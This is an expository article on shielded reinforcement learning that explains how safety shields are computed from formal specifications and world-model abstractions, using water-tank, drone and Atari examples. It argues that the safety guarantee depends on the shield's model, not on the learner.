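# Shielded reinforcement learning: whose world model the safety depends on

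## What are a model-free learner and a shield?

Shielded reinforcement learning combines a reinforcement learner with a shield. The learner is a machine learning program that finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The shield is a safety layer between the learner and its surroundings that lets through only the actions it classifies as safe. It comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do.

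### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment at each step and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A delivery drone might observe its position, fly one street north and receive a small negative reward for the time spent. It would receive a large positive reward on reaching the customer's door. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

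The standard formal environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The transition probabilities are part of the environment. An agent can act in an MDP without having a copy of it, and most reinforcement learners start without one.

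*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a drone on a grid as its running example. Buildings fill some of the cells, and the wind blows from the southwest. In one cell next to a building, the action "north" moves the drone north with probability p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it northeast into the building.

### Scores and predictions

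A model-free learner improves its behaviour from experience without representing how actions change the environment. In the simplest case, it keeps a table with one score for each pair of state and action. The score, written Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the scores. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly, without using scores.

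At first the entry for flying north from the cell by the building is arbitrary, say 0. The drone flies north a few times and nothing happens. Then it crashes, and the learner lowers the entry. After many flights the entry settles near 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10, ignoring later rewards. The score is right, but the table doesn't represent the building or the wind, and the entry would also be −10 if flying north always caused a harmless scrape that loses the drone ten points.

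A model-based agent uses a model of the environment's dynamics to plan or to train itself. If its model includes the wind, the agent can work out the same −10 before take-off, and also that one flight in ten ends in the wall, which the table leaves out. Moerland and colleagues distinguish model-based from model-free agents by their access to the dynamics. A model makes that access reversible, so the agent can look up what north would do, then go back to the same state and look up west. A model-free learner has to carry on from wherever its last action put it. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself board games, counts as model-based on this definition because it plans over the known rules of the game.

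An agent may have to learn its model before it can use it to predict outcomes. The simplest way is to count. If 10 of 100 flights north ended in a crash into the building, the estimated probability of a crash is 0.1, but the drone had to crash ten times to produce that estimate. The boundary between model-based and model-free learners is also blurred. Many model-free learners store past transitions and train on them again, and Moerland and colleagues regard such a store as something close to a model in table form. However, a store of past flights holds no information about a move that the drone has never tried.

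A world model is any representation of what the environment may do after each action. It need not be part of the learner.

### Why exploration is unsafe, even with penalties

A drone that always takes the action with the best score so far will never find a better route that it has not yet flown. It has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it does not know, and at the beginning of training that is nearly every action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, with bad results. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) still calls this a fundamental obstacle. In its example, one of two available actions brings unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward, and an agent that knows nothing else has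 no safe way to find out which is which. The simplest solution is to assume that the agent knows the safety constraint in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, hold more generally that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with the help of external knowledge.

Penalizing violations does not reliably prevent them. The penalty comes too late for the first crash, and after that other rewards can outweigh it. In the drone example, flying north past the building loses 10 points on average. If the short route saves 15 points of flying time over the detour, the policy with the highest expected return takes the short route and crashes on one flight in ten. More training will not fix this, because training aims to maximize expected return. In a simulation with wind, Könighofer and colleagues found that their unshielded drone learned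 the shortest and narrowest path, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

One can increase the penalty for catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues tried this on Atari games, in which they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the total reward the agent could get in an episode, so that no reward could outweigh a catastrophe. The agent still caused catastrophes, at a low rate that did not appear to be falling to zero. In Pong, they traced the cause to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned about situations it no longer meets. Once the agent had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough, it forgot how bad the zone was and had to go back to relearn it.

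It is uncertain how far that result applies to other learners, since it concerns a few games and the algorithms of 2017. In another simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, where the drone had to avoid a second, hostile drone, a penalised but unshielded learner eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after colliding during training. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that punishing early violations heavily can also trap an agent in a mediocre policy, because it stops exploring the risky regions where the reward is high.

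A more refined method keeps safety separate from reward. The designer gives the agent a second quantity, a cost, and trains it to maximise reward while keeping the cost under a limit. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of constrained training is the predominant approach to safe reinforcement learning. They add that it often works well in practice but gives no formal guarantee that the finished policy respects the constraint, and that catastrophic failures can still occur in deployment. Like the penalty, the cost limit influences what the agent tends to do but doesn't block a particular action when the agent chooses it.

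### The safety specification and the shield

A component can block unsafe actions only if someone has defined "unsafe". A safety specification does this by stating formally what must never happen. Every violation of it shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The drone never collides with anything" is a safety property. "The drone eventually reaches the customer" is not, because however long the drone has been flying, it may still arrive. Logicians call this second kind of requirement a liveness property. Adding a deadline, as in "The drone reaches the customer within 30 minutes", makes it a safety property, because a drone that hasn't arrived by then has already violated it.

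Engineers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so the drone's rule is G(¬collision), which means that it must not collide at any step. Rules can also govern sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often. One of its rules is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The formula deliberately leaves out the learner's own goal, here saving energy, so that the engineer can specify what is safe without knowing what the best policy will be.

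The shield enforces the specification. It should block every action that could lead to a violation and otherwise interfere as little as possible, so that the agent remains free to learn. To do this, it has to look ahead, not just check whether each action breaks the rule now. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Looking ahead requires a world model, usually an abstraction, which is a simplified model that keeps only what matters to the safety specification. For the drone, it would include the buildings and the wind but leave out the temperature and the customer's address. Engineers typically compute the shield from the specification and the abstraction before training starts.

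A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Suppose west is the only safe move from the cell next to the building. A pre-shield lets the drone's learner choose only west. With a post-shield, the learner may still choose north, but the shield changes the move to west.

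The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is largely practical. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that such versions exist for several common algorithms. The learner then chooses among the safe actions. A post-shield is easier to attach because it works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The designer can make the overrides less blunt by having the agent rank actions instead of choosing one, so that the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action.

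### Where shields came from

The idea of a component that only forbids is older than its use in machine learning. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied systems that move from one discrete state to another as events occur, such as the machines in a factory. Their supervisor watches these events and can disable some of them. It cannot prevent others, which happen by chance or through the internal workings of the system. The supervisor must keep the system within a set of legal behaviours while forbidding as little as possible. The first reactions ranged from indifference to hostility, according to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a history of the field by Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018). One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the paper was not accepted until it reached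 a third journal.

The word shield dates from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which was aimed at hardware designs too complicated to verify, or bought from a third party without source code. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Whatever goes on inside the controller, the two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have a moment of red before the green light passes from one to the other. The shield reads the controller's output and, if it breaks a rule, corrects it in the same instant. Earlier methods of enforcing rules on running programs could halt the program or delay its actions, neither of which works for a traffic light.

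The traffic-light shield needs almost no model of its environment, because its rules concern the controller's own signals and the emergency vehicle may arrive at any time. For a water tank or a drone, the rule concerns the water level or the aircraft's position, and the shield has to relate actions to those consequences. So when Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2017, they added an abstraction of the environment's dynamics to the specification. Supervisory control had used a model of the controlled system from the start. Könighofer and colleagues date the first works on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018, although they credit a 2017 journal article with introducing the concept. They also mention that Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover. Researchers first applied shields to computer games,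 and only more recently to robotics and autonomous driving.

A drone with a model-free learner and a shield thus avoids buildings that its learner does not represent. The combined system has a world model, but only in the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the safety guarantee as largely independent of the learning algorithm, while Könighofer and colleagues stress that it is always relative to the world model. Does the drone's safety then depend on the model in the shield, the learner, or both?

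## How is a shield computed from a model of the environment?

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by turning the safety specification and the abstraction into a game and solving it, without involving the learner. For every situation, the solution lists the actions that leave the agent able to avoid a violation forever. Their worked example, a hot-water tank, is small enough to check by hand.

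The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

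### Two automata

An automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol read. In this construction, a symbol is a pair (l, a), where the label l is the part of the environment's state relevant to the shield and a is the agent's action. For the tank, the label comes from the water level, and the actions are "open" and "close".

The specification automaton tracks whether the rules still hold. Standard algorithms can translate any safety specification in linear temporal logic into such an automaton. For the water level, the automaton only has to distinguish levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. A level in either outer range sends it to an error state. For the valve rule, it has to record whether the valve is open or closed, and whether the valve must stay that way for two more seconds, must stay that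 way for one more, or is free to switch. If the agent opens the valve and closes it a second later, the automaton goes to the error state even though the water level is fine.

The abstraction automaton describes the tank's physics. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 (1 in, 1 out) to 2 litres a second (2 in, none out). With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre a second. The automaton accepts every sequence of levels and valve settings within these limits and rejects all others, such as a rise from 50 to 60 litres in one second. The abstraction has to be faithful, meaning it must accept everything the real tank can do, but it may also accept behaviour the real tank never shows. Because it only separates the possible from the impossible, it contains no probabilities, and it can be finite even when the real environment has infinitely many states.

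### The safety game

Running the two automata side by side defines a safety game between the environment and the agent. Each position g pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction automaton. In each round, the environment picks a label l and the agent answers with an action a. Both automata read (l, a), which gives the next position, δ(g, l, a). The agent wins if the specification automaton never reaches its error state.

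The one exception is that the agent wins at once if the environment makes a move that the abstraction rules out, such as the ten-litre jump. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions of this kind into a single "paradise state". Without this exception, the environment could win from any position by filling the tank in a second, and no shield would exist. The assumption that the model is right is therefore part of the game's rules. The shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction, and its guarantee does not cover a tank that violates it.

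The tank's game has 602 positions after the error positions are merged in the same way. That is probably six valve conditions times a hundred water levels, plus the two merged states. The agent can win from most of these positions.

One can also derive such a game from an MDP. Könighofer and colleagues do this for their drone by removing the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the possible outcomes. If the wind would blow the drone into a building on one flight in ten, the game allows this to happen on every flight. They concede that this may be overly conservative, since it treats unlikely events like likely ones. But the guarantee holds whatever the wind does, and computing the shield doesn't require knowing how often it blows.

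### Working backwards from the violations

It is not enough for the agent to avoid the error positions. It also has to avoid every position from which the environment can force it into one. The standard algorithm finds these dangerous positions by working backwards:

D₀ = the set of error positions

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {g : for some label l, δ(g, l, a) ∈ Dᵢ for every action a}

Each round adds a position to the losing set if the environment has a move there after which every action open to the agent leads to a position already in the set. The number of positions is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing new, and the algorithm has reached a fixpoint. The remaining positions form the winning region W. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

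In their drone example, one cell lies immediately west of a building. In the part of the grid that they draw, the drone can only fly north or east. Flying east takes it into the building, and the wind can push it into the building as it flies north. The cell is therefore dangerous, even though a drone in it has not yet crashed. Later rounds add the cells from which the environment can force a crash in two steps, then three.

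Suppose the tank's valve is open and has to stay open for one more second. The level can rise by 2 litres in that time, so any level above 97 litres is dangerous. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, any level above 95 litres is dangerous, because the level may be above 97 after the first second, with another second still to go. The same reasoning applies when the valve is closed and the tank is emptying, except that the level can fall by only 1 litre a second.

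| Valve | Must keep its setting for | Dangerous levels |
|---|---|---|
| open | 1 more second | above 97 |
| open | 2 more seconds | above 95 |
| closed | 1 more second | below 2 |
| closed | 2 more seconds | below 3 |

When the valve is free to switch, no level between 1 and 99 is dangerous, because the agent can close the valve when the tank is nearly full and open it when the tank is nearly empty.

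The limits on switching follow from the table. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. From level 93, the worst case is 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is just within the limit. From any higher level, the water may be above 95 after one second, with two seconds of inflow left, so the shield doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow. From level 4, the worst case is 4 − 3 × 1 = 1. From any lower level, the tank could fall below 1 litre before the agent may open the valve again, so the shield doesn't let the agent close it below 4. A valve that is already open may stay open up to level 97, since the agent can close it a second later.

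The engineer wrote down a valve rule, two limits on the water level and four flow rates. The algorithm then computed how far ahead the agent has to act, which produced the numbers 93 and 4, neither of which appears in the specification. Both numbers depend on the flow rates in the model, so they can be wrong if those rates are wrong.

### From the winning region to a shield

A pre-shield gives the agent every action that keeps the game in the winning region:

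allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

A post-shield takes the agent's chosen action a and returns

a, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a′,

where a′ is some fixed action with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W. With the tank at level 95 and the valve closed and free to switch, "close" is the only action that either shield lets through. If there are several safe replacements, it makes no difference to safety which one the designer picks. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a post-shield is correct and interferes as little as possible with any deterministic winning strategy as its source of replacements.

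While the learner runs, the shield only looks up the current position, applies the rule, and moves to the next position according to the label and the executed action. It must track the position because the water level alone doesn't determine which actions are safe. At level 50, the agent may close a valve that has been open for a minute, but not one that it opened a second ago. A rule like "the drone never collides with anything" needs no such memory, because its specification automaton has only one state besides the error state, so the position depends only on the abstraction.

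A shield doesn't always exist. In a five-litre tank with the same flow rates, three seconds of inflow could cause an overflow from any level, and a valve that stays closed could let the tank run dry, so the winning region is empty. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the practical solution is to relax the safety requirements where possible, which here might mean letting the valve switch more often.

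### Why the shield is correct and blocks no more than it must

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first, correctness, means that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action and that no run violates the specification. At any position in W, for every label the environment may pick, the agent has an action that leads to another position in W, because otherwise the backward computation would have classified the position as dangerous. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty. Every action on it leads to W, so a run that starts in W stays there. W contains no error positions, so the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the environment does something the abstraction rules out, which never happens if the abstraction is faithful. The proof does not depend on how the agent picks an action from the list.

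Correctness alone is easy to achieve, since a shield that never lets a parked car move is correct. The other property, minimal interference, means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. To prove it, we construct an environment in which allowing the blocked action would be a mistake. Suppose the shield blocks action a after some history. Then a leads out of W, and from there the environment can force a violation without doing anything that the abstraction forbids. Consider an MDP that, at every step, picks uniformly at random among all the continuations that the abstraction accepts. Every finite sequence that the abstraction accepts has a positive probability of occurring in this MDP. A violation of a safety specification always occurs after finitely many steps, so once the agent has taken action a, the probability of a violation is positive, whatever the agent does afterwards.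 This MDP is consistent with everything the shield has observed so far, so the shield cannot rule it out and has to block a.

"Minimal" therefore means minimal for a given abstraction. Suppose the households supplied by the tank always draw at least half a litre a second. Then opening the valve at level 94 is harmless, because the worst case is 94 + 3 × 1.5 = 98.5. A shield whose abstraction allows for zero outflow still blocks it. Loosening a faithful abstraction doesn't make the system unsafe, but each added behaviour that never occurs can restrict the agent further. If the abstraction is too loose, the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

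### How small the model can be

Leaving out whatever does not affect the safety specification can make the shield's model very small. In the tank experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues used an energy curve with several local minima, which the learner had to explore, but the 602 positions include nothing about this curve. In another experiment, a car learns to drive round a block in a simulated area of 480 by 480 pixels. The learner receives the car's coordinates and heading. The shield receives only which side of the car, if any, is within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds.

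The contrast is greatest in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The learner is a deep neural network whose input is the screen image. The shield enforces two rules: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without any divers while it still has enough oxygen. The shield needs only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board, which the experimenters read from the simulator. Its model leaves out the score and the enemies. Neither rule mentions enemies, so the shield offers no protection against them.

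Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) quantify the saving in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Their main example is *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Their shield limits the probability that a ghost catches the player rather than ruling it out, but the same argument about size applies. A model for planning the whole game has to record which dots the player has eaten, and each dot doubles the number of states. Whether a ghost can catch the player depends only on the positions of the player and the ghosts, so the safety model can leave out the dots. For one maze, the full model would have roughly 10⁵⁰ states and the safety model roughly 10¹². The full model is larger by a factor of 10³⁸, about what 126 dots would produce.

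The gap also explains why the system includes a learner. Jansen and colleagues observe that with the full model and known rewards, one could in theory compute the best safe policy directly, without learning. In practice the full model is too large for that except in very small applications, so the verification algorithm works only on the safety-relevant part and the learner handles the rest by trial and error. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the scalability of shielded learning to this restriction.

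The specification determines which features of the environment the model can leave out. If the drone must also arrive within 30 minutes, its model needs the customer's address and a clock, because the shield must detect when a detour would make the drone late. Adding a rule to the specification can therefore require features that an earlier model left out.

### Where the model comes from

The tank's abstraction is easy to write by hand because four flow rates describe the physics, but most environments are harder to model. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, name modelling as one of two barriers that have kept shielding out of ordinary reinforcement learning research. The other is the lack of software connecting formal methods tools with machine learning tools. To build a model, a researcher has to describe the environment in a specialised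 language such as PRISM, which many practitioners do not know. The researcher also has to remove irrelevant details without losing the safety guarantee, which takes considerable expertise.

The TempestPy software removes most of the integration work. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and the program computes the shield and attaches it to a standard training loop. The user still has to write a translation function that turns each of the learner's observations into a state of the shield's model. For example, it might turn a drone's exact coordinates into a cell on a grid. This function is an easily overlooked part of the world model, and a mistake in it can do as much harm as a mistake in the physics. If it places the drone one cell too far west, the shield looks up the allowed actions for that cell instead of the drone's actual cell.

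MiniGridSafe automates the modelling for one family of environments. It extends MiniGrid, a popular library of small grid worlds, with hazards such as slippery tiles, actions that may repeat themselves, and other actors that patrol, wander or follow the agent. A single command converts an environment's definition into a human-readable PRISM model. If the environment contains adversarial actors, the model is a game with them as opponents. Otherwise it is an MDP. The model matches the environment by construction, and the user doesn't need to write a translation function.

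This works because the environment is itself a program, so its rules can be copied. Similar translations are planned for other libraries, including Isaac Lab, which simulates robots. For a physical robot, an automatic translation would guarantee that the shield's model matches the simulator, but someone would still have to judge whether the simulator matches the robot.

A shield can also search ahead in the program that runs the environment, without a written model. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, built such a shield for Atari games, whose rules are hidden inside an emulator, a program that imitates the console. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, and every agent they tested violated 24 of them. Agents also broke many rules that require no foresight, such as not walking out of bounds. The shield uses the emulator as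 its world model. Before each move, it tries sequences of actions over the next few steps and blocks any action that has no safe continuation.

The full version of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) reports that looking ahead five steps was enough to make two of the agents satisfy all the properties that depend only on recent actions. With n actions and H steps, the search may have to check up to nᴴ paths, or about 1.9 million for the console's 18 actions and five steps. It usually finds a safe path much sooner, because unsafe states are rare. But five steps are too few in *Bowling*, where the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. If every path within the bound is unsafe, the shield lets the agent take its chosen action. A winning region isn't limited to a fixed number of steps, and a shield that has kept the agent inside it from the start always has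 a safe action available.

### How large a model the algorithms can handle

The experiments of 2017 were small. Besides the two seconds for the car, Alshiekh and colleagues report computation times of two seconds for a 9 by 9 grid with bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, and less than a second for the tank. In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues write that state-of-the-art methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. A year later, Pranger and Könighofer sound more cautious, writing that their tool is restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state individually. They plan to replace this with symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas.

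The larger figures depend on simplifications. Jansen and colleagues handled their 10¹² states by computing the shield separately for each situation, looking only ten steps ahead, leaving out ghosts too far away to matter, and treating the remaining ghosts one at a time. This split the problem into many models of about a million states each. The largest maze, 27 by 25 cells with four ghosts, required 269,426 separate computations and took between five and six hours on a single processor core. In mazes with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from encircling the player.

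Most of the growth in states comes from moving objects, since each additional ghost multiplies the number of states by the number of places it could be. The usual remedy is to break the problem into parts. For environments that the agent can observe only in part, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into submodels that share information and computes their shields in parallel. The paper reports that this is more efficient and preserves the shield's properties, but it still lists scaling as something shielding needs to improve.

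Continuous quantities, such as speeds, angles and real water levels, cause a different difficulty because they take infinitely many values. The common approach is to lay a grid over them and treat each cell as one state, and the cells have to be small. Suppose the engineer divides the tank's safe range, from the top down, into cells of 10 litres instead of 1. The shield then has to allow for the worst level within the current cell, so each second of inflow may lift the water into the next cell up. It would bar the agent from opening the valve above level 69 instead of 93. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, find that a coarse grid is rarely sufficient and a fine one usually takes too much computation. They change the coordinates so that the cells line up better with the system's motion, which made the computation faster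 by several orders of magnitude in three case studies. In two of the three, they needed knowledge of the system to find suitable coordinates. It is also hard to work out which cells a system with complicated dynamics can reach from a given cell. The tool that Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present in *Uppaal Coshy* approximates the answer by running simulations from each cell. A simulation can miss a rare path out of a cell, so the resulting abstraction may not be faithful, and the correctness proof covers only faithful ones. Könighofer and colleagues also mention methods that avoid the grid, for example by enclosing all the states a system might reach in a geometric shape.

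## Which of the two carries the safety guarantee?

The correctness proof for a shield requires a faithful abstraction, but it sets no comparable condition for the learner. The proof still holds with any other policy in the learner's place, but it fails if the shield's model is false.

### Exchanging the learner

Suppose we replace the learner that controls the hot-water tank with a program that always chooses "open". If the valve is already open, a post-shield carries out this choice until the level passes 97 litres. Then the shield closes the valve and doesn't open it again until the households have drawn the level down to 93. Heating the water may be expensive, but the tank doesn't overflow. A program that always chooses "close" can't empty the tank either, because the shield opens the valve when the level falls below 2 litres and keeps it open until the level is back at 4.

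Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, state the result for all policies at once. In their framework, a policy is any function that assigns probabilities to the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. A shield turns each policy π into a shielded policy T(π). Let Π be the set of all policies, and Safe the set of policies that reach a bad state with probability zero. The classical shield then satisfies

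T(π) ∈ Safe for every π ∈ Π.

Π includes even a policy that picks actions at random and one that uses perfect information about the environment to seek a violation. It also includes a learner still in training, because a policy may depend on all past events that changed the learner's scores. The guarantee therefore holds from the first training step. The classical shield also never interferes with a policy that is already safe, but Heck and colleagues show that, in general, no shield can both guarantee safety and leave safe policies alone once the specification tolerates some probability of a violation.

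An engineer could also train a policy first and then prove that policy safe. Such a proof needs a world model too, but it also depends on the policy, so further training invalidates it. A shield's proof covers every policy the learner produces, including those nobody has examined.

A pre-shield requires only that the learner choose from the list of allowed actions, because the proof covers only runs in which every executed action was on that list. In practice, the training software enforces this by making the forbidden actions unavailable. A post-shield doesn't have this requirement.

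### Exchanging the model

Now suppose the learner stays the same but the water company raises the pressure. The open valve lets in up to 3 litres a second, but the shield's abstraction still has a maximum of 2. At level 93, the shield lets the learner open the valve, which then has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, the water reaches 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres and overflows the 100-litre tank.

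The shield may also stop working altogether. If the level rises by 3 litres in one second, which the abstraction rules out, the game enters the "paradise state", where the agent has already won and every action counts as winning. A shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe would therefore block nothing from then on.

The tank will not overflow if the learner never opens the valve above 80 litres and closes it as soon as it is allowed to, because the level then never passes 89 litres. In that case, the tank's safety depends on the learner's behaviour, not on the theorem. Nobody has proved anything about that behaviour, and further training could change it.

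The difference between the two exchanges is visible in the logical form of the result:

For every environment that conforms to the abstraction, and for every policy, no shielded run violates the specification.

The safety guarantee covers many environments and many policies, but it places conditions only on the environments. In their 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees "are always relative to the world model". They don't depend on the learner in the same way, so a better or worse learner doesn't change their strength.

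### The theorem and its premises

Written out in full, the theorem is a conditional. Suppose that

1. the real environment never does anything that the abstraction excludes,
2. the shield receives the correct label at every step,
3. the run starts in the winning region,
4. the software has computed the winning region correctly, and
5. the environment receives only actions that the shield allows.

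Then no run violates the specification, whichever policy chooses the actions.

None of these premises concerns the learner's reward, training or observations. Alshiekh and colleagues do list one assumption about the learner, that it accepts the shield's current state as an input, but they use this assumption only in their argument about learning, not in their proof of safety.

A conditional guarantee is only as good as the evidence for its premises. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to account for doubts about the model. If a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The true probability may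 be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but the proof gives no grounds for assuming so.

### What the user has to trust

Anyone who relies on the tank's shield has to trust the abstraction, the sensor that supplies the labels, the specification, the software that computed the shield, and the shield's control over the valve.

Engineers can guard against some errors in the abstraction by making it looser. If they had allowed for an inflow of 3 litres a second from the start, the guarantee would still have held when the pressure rose, but the learner could have opened the valve only up to level 90 instead of 93.

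A faulty sensor can be worse than a faulty abstraction, because it can make the shield force an accident. Suppose the level sensor sticks when the tank holds 1 litre. The shield has to open the valve and keep it open as long as the sensor reads 1. The constant reading looks plausible, because the level would stay at 1 if a litre flowed in and a litre flowed out every second. But if nobody draws any water, the tank passes 99 litres within 98 seconds. Even a learner with its own working sensor can't prevent this, because the shield overrides it whenever it chooses "close".

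Cameras make the problem harder because software has to turn the image into a label. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If a drone's camera software mistakes a glass wall for open air, the shield will let the drone fly into it.

The theorem also doesn't show that the specification is the right one. The tank's rules cover only the water level and the valve, so a tank that follows them counts as safe even if its water is cool enough for bacteria to grow in. This kind of mistake is hard to find by checking the proof, because the proof is correct.

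The software is easier to deal with because the user can check its result without repeating the computation. A separate program can confirm that the winning region contains no error positions and that, for each position and label, at least one action leads back into the region. If both are true, a bug in the solver can't have made the region unsafe. The user still has to trust the checking program and the translation of the specification and the abstraction into automata.

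Finally, the shield must control every action that reaches the environment. A maintenance switch that directly opens the valve bypasses the shield, and so does a default setting that takes effect when the shield responds too late. The theorem covers even a hostile policy that always picks the most dangerous action in the model, but it doesn't cover a program that can rewrite the shield's table or disconnect the sensor, because the model doesn't include those actions.

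Much of this list applies beyond shields. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works on systems that use world models for planning, control and evaluation. According to the review, errors in observations, memory, dynamics, evaluation, execution or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions, so accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe.

### Seaquest, where the learner and the shield have different inputs

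In the *Seaquest* experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield had access to the simulator's state. The experimenters treated the learner as a black box, and the shield changed only the actions that would have broken one of the two rules about surfacing. With the shield in place, the submarine never broke either rule, and the learner performed about as well as without it.

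This result did not require knowing whether the neural network could read the oxygen gauge in the image. Even if the network had ignored the gauge, the shield would still have made the submarine surface in time.

In the experiment, safety clearly didn't depend on the learner's knowledge, but the conditions were unusually good. The simulator stores the exact oxygen reserve, so the shield's labels were always correct. If the shield had needed to read the gauge from the screen, as the learner did, an image recognition error could have broken the theorem's second premise. A real submarine would likewise need sensors for oxygen and depth.

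### Learning good behaviour is a separate guarantee

A random policy behind a shield never floods the tank, but it doesn't save energy either. The learner has to find a policy that does, and a separate argument shows that the shield need not prevent this. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment and the shield into a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and a shield state q. With a pre-shield, only the allowed actions are available in each pair, and their transition probabilities are unchanged. With a post-shield, the learner can still choose a blocked action, but it has the effect of the action that replaces it. Either way, the product is an ordinary MDP, so any learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs also converges behind the shield.

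For this to work, the shield must not change over time. Suppose the drone's learner chooses "north" next to a building, and the shield replaces it with "west" in the first week and "south" in the second. The same choice in the same state then has different consequences over time, which no single MDP can describe. The shield may pick its replacement at random, as long as the probabilities stay constant for each combination of state and choice. Könighofer and colleagues extend the condition to pre-shields, whose restrictions must also stay the same.

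In general, the learner also has to know the state of the shield. If it observes only the tank's water level, "close" sometimes works and sometimes doesn't at the same level. The learner doesn't need this input when the specification needs no memory and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction. For the learner, learning behind the shield is then the same as learning in an ordinary MDP.

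Safety and convergence therefore depend on different conditions. The product MDP exists for any fixed shield, even one computed from a false model, so the learner can still converge after the water pressure rises, but the best policy available to it may occasionally flood the tank. A shield that keeps changing its replacements falls outside the convergence argument, but the drone remains safe if every replacement keeps it in the winning region of a faithful model.

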